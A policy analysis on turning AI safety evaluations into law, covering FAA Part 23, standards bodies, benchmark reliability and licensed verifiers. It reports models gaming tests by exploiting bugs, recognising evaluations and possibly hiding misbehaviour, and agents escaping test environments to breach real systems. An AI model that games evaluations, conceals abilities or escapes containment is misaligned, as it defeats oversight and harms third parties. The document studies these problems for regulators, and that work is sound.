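The US rules for small aircraft state the required safety result and leave the method to standards that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has accepted. The rules are in Part 23 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations and cover aeroplanes with up to 19 passenger seats and a maximum take-off weight of 19,000 pounds or less. A manufacturer has to show that its design meets the rules before the FAA will certify it.

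Until 2017, Part 23 set detailed technical requirements. For example, the warning that an aeroplane was about to stall (lose lift because its wings meet the air at too steep an angle) had to begin at least 5 knots above the stalling speed in certain tests. This was easy to check, but such detailed rules were written for conventional aeroplanes, so manufacturers with unusual designs often had to negotiate special conditions or exemptions.

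The Small Airplane Revitalization Act of 2013 required the FAA to change this by December 2015. The FAA published the new rule a year late, and it took effect in August 2017. The rule requires "a clear and distinctive stall warning" with enough margin to prevent a pilot from stalling by accident, but it no longer specifies that margin in knots. Section 23.2010 requires the manufacturer to use "a means of compliance, which may include consensus standards, accepted by the Administrator" of the FAA.

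A manufacturer now goes through these steps:

1. It works out which requirements apply. They vary with the number of passengers and the aeroplane's speed.
2. For each requirement, it chooses a means of compliance that the FAA has already accepted, or proposes its own and asks the FAA to accept it.
3. It carries out the tests and calculations and gives the FAA the results.
4. The FAA decides whether the design complies. If it does, the FAA issues a type certificate.

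Most of the accepted methods come from ASTM International, a private standards body whose committee on general aviation includes manufacturers and regulators. In May 2018 the FAA accepted 63 means of compliance based on ASTM standards, some only with its own changes. It can accept later versions by publishing a notice, without amending Part 23. Manufacturers can still use much of the old detailed rule as a means of compliance.

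The manufacturer bears the burden of proof throughout. Under the European presumption, by contrast, officials have to disprove conformity once a company has followed the standard. The FAA also kept numbers in the rule where it thought they belonged. For example, small low-speed landplanes must still be able to climb at a gradient of at least 8.3% with all engines running. A rule can therefore state a required result for some hazards and a specific figure for others.

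An AI law that followed this pattern might require a developer to show that its model doesn't give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. An agency would publish the tests it accepted, and developers could propose others. The company with the twenty questions would have to submit them to the agency and have them accepted before relying on them, and the agency could refuse.

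Three differences make this harder for AI than for aircraft. A test pilot can fly an aeroplane to the edge of a stall and see whether the warning comes in time, but nobody can ethically test a model by having volunteers make a weapon, so every biology test measures a substitute. ASTM's committee could also start from decades of detailed FAA rules and accident investigations, while an AI standards body would have to invent much of its material. Finally, a manufacturer can't get its type certificate until the FAA is satisfied, but neither the EU Act nor the House bill requires approval before a release, so a developer could release a model while still disputing whether its test method is acceptable.

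The acceptance step would still be useful, because it separates writing a method from giving it legal force and allows better tests to be accepted later. But Part 23 isn't evidence that good standards will appear once a law requires them, because most of the aviation standards already existed.

### Industry capture

Companies have the most experience of testing frontier models and the most to gain from easy tests, so a standards committee with members from these companies may write a standard the companies already pass. JTC 21, which drafts the European AI standards, draws its experts from national standards bodies, and large companies can afford to send people to years of meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the committee's members worked for companies or consultancies. The European Ombudsman's letter *Meeting concerning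 how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* is part of an inquiry into how the Commission oversees this work. The Ombudsman says the complaint behind the inquiry followed exchanges with the Commission about JTC 21's transparency rules and mix of experts.

Haste can make the imbalance worse. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC asked for a drafting group made up of experts who were already active in the work. This is a sensible way to meet a deadline, but it excludes anyone who had been unable to take part before.

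Defenders of the system answer that officials have the last word. European Commission staff observe JTC 21's meetings but don't draft, and the Commission reviews each standard before citing it. The FAA has accepted some ASTM standards only with changes, which suggests that such review can work. But the officials must know enough to spot a weak test, and a regulator with a few dozen technical staff might struggle to do that in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control at once.

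The risk that industry will dominate a standards committee is also a poor argument for looser techniques. Even such a committee includes competitors and some outsiders, whereas under California's law each developer writes its own method, with no public enquiry and no official who can reject it.

### Public access

People should be able to read the law that applies to them, but standards bodies often fund themselves by selling their standards. They also work largely in private. The *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation, notes that all ongoing AI standards projects are confidential and tells readers who want details to contact their national standards body. Each European standard does go through a public enquiry before it is adopted.

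Courts have moved towards free access to standards that are part of the law. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had wrongly refused to release a group of harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety. It held that such standards are part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them. In 2023 a US federal appeals court decided that a non-profit group could post standards online for free once they had become law.

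Standards bodies reply that somebody has to pay for the drafting, and that free copies could destroy their income. The simplest answer is for governments to pay for any standard they give legal force. For a few AI test methods, the cost would be small. A free standard could include the protocol, the scoring rules and some sample questions, while testers keep the remaining questions private so that developers can't train their models on them.

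### Delegating law to private bodies

A more basic objection is that legislators shouldn't let private organisations make law. The US Supreme Court took this view in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), striking down an act that let large coal producers and miners' representatives set binding hours and wages for the whole industry. If Congress required AI developers to pass whatever test an industry association adopted, a developer outside the association could make the same objection.

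American law allows private bodies to help if a public authority keeps control. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a scheme in which a private company calculated figures for a telecommunications fund, because the company was subordinate to the Federal Communications Commission. Part 23 fits this pattern well, since an ASTM standard has no effect under the rule until the FAA accepts the standard. The House bill's rulemaking power also meets this condition fairly easily, because the official would issue the minimum requirements even if the ideas came from industry.

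The EU gets a similar result in a different way. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), its Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law even though a private body wrote it, partly because of the Commission's role in requesting, supervising and citing it. A provider can comply without following the standard. In practice that freedom may matter little, because the provider then loses the presumption of compliance and has to persuade the Commission that its own method is adequate.

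The term "widely-accepted" also raises the delegation problem, though less obviously. If it means whatever most developers do, then developers collectively set the standard, without an official adopting it or the procedures a standards body would follow. The Under Secretary could prevent this by listing the accepted methods in the regulations.

### Obsolescence

A law that names a particular edition of a standard keeps requiring that edition after specialists have stopped using it. US workplace-safety rules still cite some private standards from the 1960s, which the government adopted in bulk in the early 1970s and never replaced. Outdated standards are a more serious problem for AI than for ladders, because an AI benchmark can stop distinguishing between models within months, and a developer could then pass the legally required test with a dangerous model.

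Legislators can instead refer to the "latest version" of a standard. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, did this with NIST's risk framework. NIST is a public agency, so the reference doesn't give power to a private body. If a private body wrote the standard, the same wording would let that body change the law whenever it published a new edition, which makes the delegation objection much stronger.

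Periodic review avoids that problem if the reviews lead to changes. The yearly review in the House bill is frequent by the standards of federal regulation, but the Under Secretary could complete it and leave an old test in place. A law could instead make each acceptance expire after, say, twelve months, so that an old test loses its legal status unless the agency renews it. Developers would still have to show the safety result after a test expired, using another accepted method or one they had persuaded the agency to accept.

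## Whether present test methods are reliable enough to be written into law

An agency gives a test method legal weight by accepting it, so the agency needs to know how much it can trust the results. Some kinds of evaluation come much closer than others to measuring the harm that legislators want to prevent.

| Kind of evaluation | What testers do | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
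| Question benchmark | Put a fixed set of questions to the model and mark the answers | Knowledge and short reasoning | Answering questions differs from doing the work |
| Task suite | Give the model tools and set it jobs, such as repairing software | Whether it can finish a job, and how long a job it can handle | Results depend heavily on tools and scoring |
| Simulated cyber range | Let the model attack a practice network and count the steps it completes | Ability to carry out a long attack | Practice networks often have no human defenders |
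| Human uplift trial | Give the model to some people and not to others, then compare their work | How much the model helps people | Slow, expensive and often too small |
| Expert adversarial testing | Have specialists try to defeat the model's safeguards | Whether a skilled person can get past them | Finding nothing proves little |

Most published scores come from question benchmarks and task suites, because software can mark them quickly and consistently across models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the EU, warns in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that automatic marking can push testers towards abilities that are easy for software to score. A biology quiz is far easier to mark than a volunteer's work at a laboratory bench.

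### One model, three time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. Testers run the model on many tasks of different lengths and fit a curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *H*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *H* is the time horizon, and *β* controls how fast that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, *p* is one half.

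In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using prohibited strategies. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. The result depended on how METR treated those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Covered by a 24-hour rule? |
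|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes |

A law that placed stricter duties on any model with a time horizon of 24 hours or more would exempt GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's standard scoring but cover it under the alternatives, even though the model and its answers would be the same.

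Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether the model did the job. But a model that finds a hidden answer has shown some skill at getting around a computer system's limits, and legislators worried about cyberattacks wouldn't want to score that as zero. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so that isn't a neutral choice either.

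Writing METR's standard scoring into the law wouldn't settle whether the model exceeds 24 hours either, because the interval runs from 5 to 40 hours. METR has also warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Intervals can be wide even for models that don't cheat a lot. For an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

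METR didn't consider any of its three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. That judgement was reasonable, but a statute containing only a number would not allow regulators to make one like it.

### How the harness changes a score

GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, when tested in two different harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness is the same for every company and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

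| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The same model scored from 17.5% to 99.9%. It did better with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter harness than at maximum effort in the Standard one. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800, less than the $26,100 for the 62.7% run.

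*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect that OpenAI had found with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Much of the press then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures came from different harnesses. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this mistake. A regulator comparing two developers' reports could easily make the same mistake.

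ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter harness to see what a model can do with features its maker designed. For a law about dangerous abilities, results with the maker's features matter more, because customers can often use them. But a developer trying to stay under an 80% threshold would choose the Standard harness, and could defend it as the neutral option. Officials face the same choice with the NSA's classified cyber benchmark, and outsiders can't check what they chose.

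### Errors in the tests

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems. The model being tested writes a fix for each, and hidden tests check it. The benchmark has had some influence on safety decisions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the ability to complete software tasks as a key part of one risk level in the company's Preparedness Framework.

Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. The company's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them (about 82). In one case, the hidden tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so they rejected correct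 fixes that used another name.

Those 82 problems make up 16.4% of the full benchmark, so a model that always wrote a correct fix but never guessed the unstated requirements would score at most about 84%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently with help from its training data. Every leading model OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. A legal threshold of 85% would therefore have been most likely to cover models that had already seen the answers.

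OpenAI has an interest in blaming the test when its models fail. It also audited only the hard problems, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the other 362. But it gave specific examples that anyone can check, and it later withdrew its support for the replacement test too.

That replacement was SWE-bench Pro, on which leading models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated review, with researchers making the final decisions, found faults in 200 of the 731 public tasks, and a separate group of engineers found faults in 249. Some tests were too strict, and others were so incomplete that an unfinished fix could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already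 dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

Naming a benchmark doesn't determine which of its questions a developer uses. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Sonnet 3.7 on 489, while Epoch used 484. Tasks were usually left out because they didn't run properly on the tester's computers. A model that could solve 400 of the 500 tasks would score between 79% and 84% on a set of 477, depending on which 23 were left out.

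Benchmarks written by experts also contain such errors. Mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems with mostly private answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the corrected version described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, the hardest set, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed another seven.

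### Benchmarks that models outgrow

When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13% and GPT-5.4 Pro 38%, and in September 2026, 14 months after the launch, OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to separate the best models. Epoch's corrections affected 19 of the 50 problems, so they can't explain a rise of more than 90 points.

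If an agency had accepted Tier 4 at its launch and reviewed it once a year, the test would have been saturated about two months after the first review. How much this matters depends on the rule. The EU Act compares a model with the most advanced ones, and a test can't support that comparison if they all score 98%. Under a rule with a fixed capability threshold, a saturated test can still identify weaker models that fall below the threshold, as long as the test's maximum is above it.

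*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, avoids several of these faults. It uses 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved by August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The budget is $300 per problem, so testing a model on all of them costs at most $20,400. Models had no existing answers to memorise, and the marking doesn't depend on an answer key. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), although it scored 98% on Tier 4. But this design works only when a computer can prove an answer right or wrong, which isn't possible for a laboratory procedure.

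### How much a small test can establish

A score also varies by chance, because testers use only some of the questions they could have asked. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates benchmark accuracy (how well a model does on the exact questions in a test) from generalised accuracy (how well it would do on all similar questions). Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without a clear difference in generalised accuracy. A safety law is nearly always about generalised accuracy, since an attacker won't use the test's questions.

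For a test with *n* questions and a score of *p*, the usual 95% interval for generalised accuracy is roughly

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in FrontierMath, or 37.5%. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on similar problems is 24% to 51%. Narrowing that to three points on either side would take about 1,000 problems, and a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours to solve.

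The same benchmark shows that even a large difference in scores can be due to chance when the sample is small. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of those 48 problems. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the company's model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of the ones Epoch withheld. An advantage from prior access should have produced the opposite pattern, and Epoch didn't find the gap statistically significant.

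Repeating a test can also change the result. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs. It solved only four of them both times, so it solved eight different problems, or 17%, at least once. A 15% threshold would exempt the model if officials counted a single run, but cover it if they counted every problem solved in either run.

How much repetition helps depends on the task. NIST found that the models it studied averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and one about formal logic. A model tended to get the same table question right every time or wrong every time, but was less consistent on the logic problems. An attacker who could keep trying would gain more on tasks like the logic problems, even though the average scores are the same.

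### Cyber ranges and laboratory trials

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a test that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over. Because AISI counts completed steps, it can measure progress long before any model finishes. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts.

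Completing AISI's range is much better evidence of danger than a high quiz score, because the model has to combine many skills over a long period. But three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. The range also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A success therefore shows that a model can probably attack a weakly defended network, but not how it would do against a bank with a security team.

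In the largest laboratory trial so far, the research organisation Active Site tested how much language models helped beginners in biology. Between June and August 2025, it recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. It randomly assigned some to use language models and the internet, and the rest to use only the internet. Both groups attempted five tasks that together represented the stages of producing a virus.

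In the group with models, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the internet group. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. A later analysis that pooled the results estimated that people with models were 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

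If a law restricted models that at least doubled a beginner's chance of success, this trial could not establish whether the law applied. The interval includes a lower success rate, no effect, and more than a doubling. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, or roughly four times as many people overall as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. The results also came out only in February 2026, after developers had released stronger models. Trials like this provide the best evidence on whether a model helps people do physical work, but they are too slow to repeat for every release.

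### Models that recognise a test

A model shows evaluation awareness when it detects signs that it is being tested. If it then behaves differently, it may look safer or less capable than it is. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for humans. Models have improved greatly since then.

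A model that detects a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. Testers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but the International Network points out that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that nobody has a settled way to measure this.

METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a good deal about its test environment. It was partly reassured that the model misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection. A test that finds little misbehaviour therefore becomes harder to interpret as models improve, and checking the result requires access to the developer's internal systems as well as testing before release.

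A rule can't remove evaluation awareness, but it can require testers to report signs of it and to make test conditions resemble ordinary use. It can also require developers to compare test results with how the model behaves after release. If the two differ, the law should let officials reopen a decision that relied on the test.

### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a cyber evaluation's environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR investigated in August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency.

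These incidents caused the kind of harm the evaluations existed to prevent. If a law requires every covered developer to test for cyberattack, it will increase the number of such tests, and some developers will have less experience of containment than OpenAI or Anthropic. An accepted method should therefore include conditions for running the test safely:

- a written list of the systems the model may interact with;
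- isolation from everything else, which someone outside the test team checks before the run;
- live monitoring by a person with the authority to stop the test;
- complete logs that the developer must keep;
- a deadline for informing the owner of any outside system that the test reaches.

Containment can make a test less realistic. An attacker's model would have internet access, so a model without it may do worse in the test than in a real attack. A simulated internet partly solves this, but it costs more to build and a model may detect that it is fake. Legislators shouldn't let developers resolve this by running risky tests on live networks, because a mistake would harm people who never agreed to take part.

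### What standards bodies and institutes have published

Most official American guidance comes from CAISI and the rest of NIST. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced a draft on automated benchmarks in January 2026, states that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". The draft is voluntary and covers how to choose a benchmark, run it, and report the results. CAISI expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later.

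CAISI has also searched its past evaluations for cheating and published advice on it. NIST warns that spot checks may miss rare cheating and encourages evaluators to use AI tools to search the full transcripts. In August 2026, NIST invited comments on *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which sets out a four-stage method that organisations can use to build assessments for their own needs. The method helps them decide what to measure but doesn't set a test for catastrophic risk.

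NIST has also begun work towards a formal standard. The outline in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* puts specific test methods in an appendix, partly because some aren't mature yet. NIST also asks for comments on how the proposal would fit with existing guidance from ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies. In 2025, those bodies published ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, a technical specification that adapts general software-testing practice to AI systems. It explains how to plan and document tests but doesn't set a level at which a model is considered dangerous.

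The International Network's guide, published in July 2026, has the most detailed advice on drawing out a model's abilities. Testers should divide their questions into three sets: a handful for exploring, typically 70–80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and 20–30% that they don't look at until the final run. Otherwise they may tune the model to the questions that produce the score. The guide also recommends writing down and approving the plan before testing begins (preregistration), reporting uncertainty, and checking automatic markers against human judgement.

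Legislators could turn much of this into legal requirements, but the guide covers only automated evaluations, mostly of capabilities. It leaves out uplift trials, expert assessments, safeguard testing and the interpretation of results, and it refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents. The published guidance is therefore strongest on question benchmarks, which are usually the weakest evidence of whether a model could help cause a catastrophe.

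NIST is also trying to solve the problem of leaked answers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with models that interpret images as well as text. Unseen data would also help with many dangerous-capability tests, although badly written questions would still be a problem.

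### Fixing a benchmark or fixing a process

A law can name a benchmark and a pass mark, or it can set out how developers must design, run and report their tests.

| Problem | If the law fixes a benchmark | If the law fixes a process |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating changes the score | The named edition's scoring rule decides | Developer reports the result under each reasonable rule |
| The harness changes the score | The named harness decides | Developer must make a serious effort to find the strongest one |
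| Questions are faulty | They stay binding until officials amend the rule | Testers can replace them and explain why |
| Models outgrow the test | The test stays in force | Acceptance ends on the review date |
| Developer prefers an easy test | It has little choice | Officials must judge whether its effort was adequate |

A fixed benchmark offers the same certainty as a fixed edition of a standard, and it lets officials compare developers' results. These advantages are worth much less if the test is flawed. If SWE-bench Verified had given developers a presumption of conformity, officials would have had to rely on an audit by one of the companies they regulate to rebut it.

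A process rule for the earlier example might read:

> The developer must estimate the model's time horizon on software tasks. It must use the most effective tools and prompts it can reasonably build, and describe what it tried. It must publish a 95% interval under each reasonable way of scoring attempts that broke the test's rules. A second team must repeat the test from the written protocol. The model is covered if the upper end of any interval exceeds 24 hours. The agency's acceptance of the protocol ends after twelve months unless the agency renews it.

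Using the upper end of the interval would cover GPT-5.6 Sol however METR scored the cheating, because even the standard method gives an upper limit of 40 hours. It would exempt GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose upper limit was less than six hours. It would also give developers a reason to test thoroughly, since a small or careless test usually produces a wide interval and leaves the model covered. The drawback is that a leading model would probably stay covered until someone built tasks long enough to measure it.

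An interval accounts only for chance, though. If a model hides its ability or the tester uses weak prompts, more attempts will produce a narrower interval around the wrong figure. Having a second team repeat the test can catch mistakes in how it was run, but not faults in the questions if both teams use the same ones. For these problems, the rule depends on the duty to draw out the model's abilities, which is the hardest part to enforce. A developer can list many methods it tried, and only someone who knows the field can tell whether it left out an obvious one.

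Some tests also cost much less to replicate than others. Repeating an ARC-AGI-3 run costs tens of thousands of dollars or less, but repeating a biology trial with 640 people would be a major project. For such trials, instead of requiring replication, a law could require developers to register the plan in advance and give officials the full data.

A process rule can still contain numbers, such as a minimum number of attempts at each task or the twelve-month limit on acceptance. These numbers should remain sensible for years, but a pass mark on a named benchmark may not. FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted only 14 months, not much longer than the gap of about a year between the governor signing New York's RAISE Act and the act taking effect.

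## Who tests or checks, and what their findings trigger

If a developer's tests leave out an obvious way of drawing out a model's abilities, someone has to notice, and someone needs the power to act. Current laws and proposals give these jobs to the developer's own staff, private auditors, licensed verifiers or government testers.

| Arrangement | Access to the model | Expertise | Independence | Power after a bad result |
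|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tests itself | Complete | Knows the model best | None | Can hold back its own release |
| Private auditor checks compliance (Illinois SB 315) | Records, staff and systems needed for the audit | Stronger on procedures than on AI | Partial, since the developer is the client | Reports what it found |
| Licensed IVO judges adequacy (FRONTIER Act) | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Depends on who applies for a licence | Partial: government licenses it, developer hires it | Recommends changes; refers imminent dangers |
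| Public body tests (CAISI, UK AISI, AI Office) | By agreement for the first two; the AI Office can demand it | Strong, but few staff | From the industry, though not from politicians | Only the AI Office's findings can lead to a binding order |

A developer's staff can switch off a model's safeguards and run a new test the same day, which outsiders can't easily do. They can also delay a release without asking anyone, though their employer loses money when they do. OpenAI's tighter controls on Astra suggest that self-testing sometimes leads to costly precautions, though the company could have interpreted the same results differently.

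Outsiders will probably find the work harder as models improve. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for every frontier developer, says that people increasingly struggle to understand why models do what they do.

### Compliance and adequacy

Suppose the developer with the twenty biology questions promises in its framework to release a model only if it gets fewer than twelve right. The model gets nine right and the developer releases it. An auditor checking compliance would confirm the score and report that the developer had kept its promise. An assessor judging adequacy would ask whether the quiz was a good enough test and probably conclude that it wasn't.

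A developer can also depart from its framework and still test far better than the company with the quiz. For example, it might promise fifty attempts at each of a hundred demanding tasks but make only forty-five.

Illinois's SB 315 requires a compliance audit. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would require a similar audit for large developers. The auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied" with its framework, explains any material departures, and assesses its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

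Audits like this can catch a realistic failure, such as a company skipping a promised test because a launch date is close. They can do little about weak or vague promises unless the Under Secretary's minimum requirements for frameworks are specific enough to rule them out.

An auditor also needs evidence from the time of the decision. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight under the House bill would begin too late without "contemporaneous records" and truly independent verification. If a company can record its reasons for a release months later, it may make a rushed decision look careful. The bill requires developers to keep audit reports, and to keep the material behind an IVO's assessment for five years, but it imposes no general duty to record each safety decision as they make it. The Under Secretary could add that duty by regulation.

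Staff who watched the decision can also provide evidence. Under the FRONTIER Act, members of the public could confidentially report a critical safety incident, such as stolen weights, but an employee who knew that a required test had never taken place would have no equivalent channel. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* slightly overstates this gap when it objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. The bill also contains no protection against retaliation. A separate whistleblower bill has been in a House committee since May 2025 without a markup, the session in which members amend and vote on a bill.

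### Licensing a verifier

Under the House bill, the very largest developers would need an independent verification organisation (IVO) as well as a compliance auditor. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Getting and using a licence would work like this:

1. The applicant sends the Under Secretary a plan. It proposes the benchmarks and methods it will use, and explains how it will keep them current, how it will prescribe corrections and check that developers make them, and what qualifications its staff have.
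2. The Under Secretary decides whether the applicant is independent of the AI industry and whether every element of the plan is adequate. Expert panels on particular risks can advise on this.
3. A very large developer hires the IVO and gives it access to whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted records. The developer can impose security rules, but only narrow ones, and the IVO must report any material limit on what it could see.
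4. The IVO reports at least every six months, to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
5. If new information undermines an earlier finding that the developer was adequately safe, the IVO has seven days to send a supplementary report.

Sending the report to the developer and officials at the same time prevents the developer from asking for a softer draft before officials see it. The compliance auditor is in a weaker position, because the developer receives the audit report first and can forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes.

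Developers might not have to hire an IVO until about two years after enactment, even if everyone met their deadlines. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, applicants then need time to apply, and developers get a year from the day the first IVO with room for a client receives its licence. A company that entered the top tier later would have only 90 days to find an IVO.

The text also sets a very high standard for approval. Every element of the plan must be adequate "to ensure" that the models an IVO assesses reach acceptable levels of safety, and no present test method can ensure that. A strict official could therefore refuse every applicant, so the year would never start, though a practical one would read "ensure" as something closer to "give good reason to believe".

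### Losing the licence

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if its plan was materially misleading, if it seriously departed from the plan, if it lost its independence, or if technology made its methods obsolete. The IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified failed to achieve acceptable safety, unless it could show that it had reported the failure, recommended adequate corrections, and been ignored.

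Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has promoted the IVO model for years, sees this as the bill's main attraction. Congress sets one public standard without writing a test method into law, competing verifiers improve their methods, and verifiers whose work turns out badly lose their licences. The arrangement would adapt faster than a fixed benchmark. An IVO could stop using a test such as FrontierMath Tier 4 as soon as the test was saturated, if its approved plan allowed such updates.

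It is less certain that revocation would discipline bad verifiers, because a verified model's failure can be hard to recognise. A model with a 5% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe will probably cause none this year, so its IVO will look competent. One good way for the Under Secretary to check an IVO without waiting for a disaster is to order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate its findings. If a second IVO regularly found dangers that the first had missed, the Under Secretary would have evidence for revoking the first one's licence.

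The defence available to IVOs also encourages them to list every flaw they can think of. An IVO that recommended ninety corrections, some of them important, would be better protected than one that recommended only the four most important, although the developer would learn less from the longer report.

Revoking a licence would be harder in practice if there were few IVOs. After the auditor Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four firms were left to audit most large American companies, and officials have worried ever since about losing another. If three IVOs served all the very large developers, revoking one licence would leave several developers looking for a replacement at the same time. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence.

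The bill protects a licensed IVO from nearly all lawsuits over injuries in a catastrophe. The exception is death or serious injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which the claimant would have to prove with clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms would take the work, since a single claim could be larger than the whole market for verification. But this protection leaves verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes almost entirely through their licences, so their accountability depends heavily on the Under Secretary's willingness to revoke them.

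Two California bills from 2025 proposed other versions of private assessment. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 also relied on officially approved private assessors, but an early version would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury and property damage. That would give developers a reason to volunteer, but also to look for whichever assessor certifies most easily. AB 1405 would set up a state register of AI auditors and let people report auditors' misconduct. Registration would make auditors traceable but, unlike the federal licence, wouldn't involve any official judgement of their methods.

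### The acceptable-risk test

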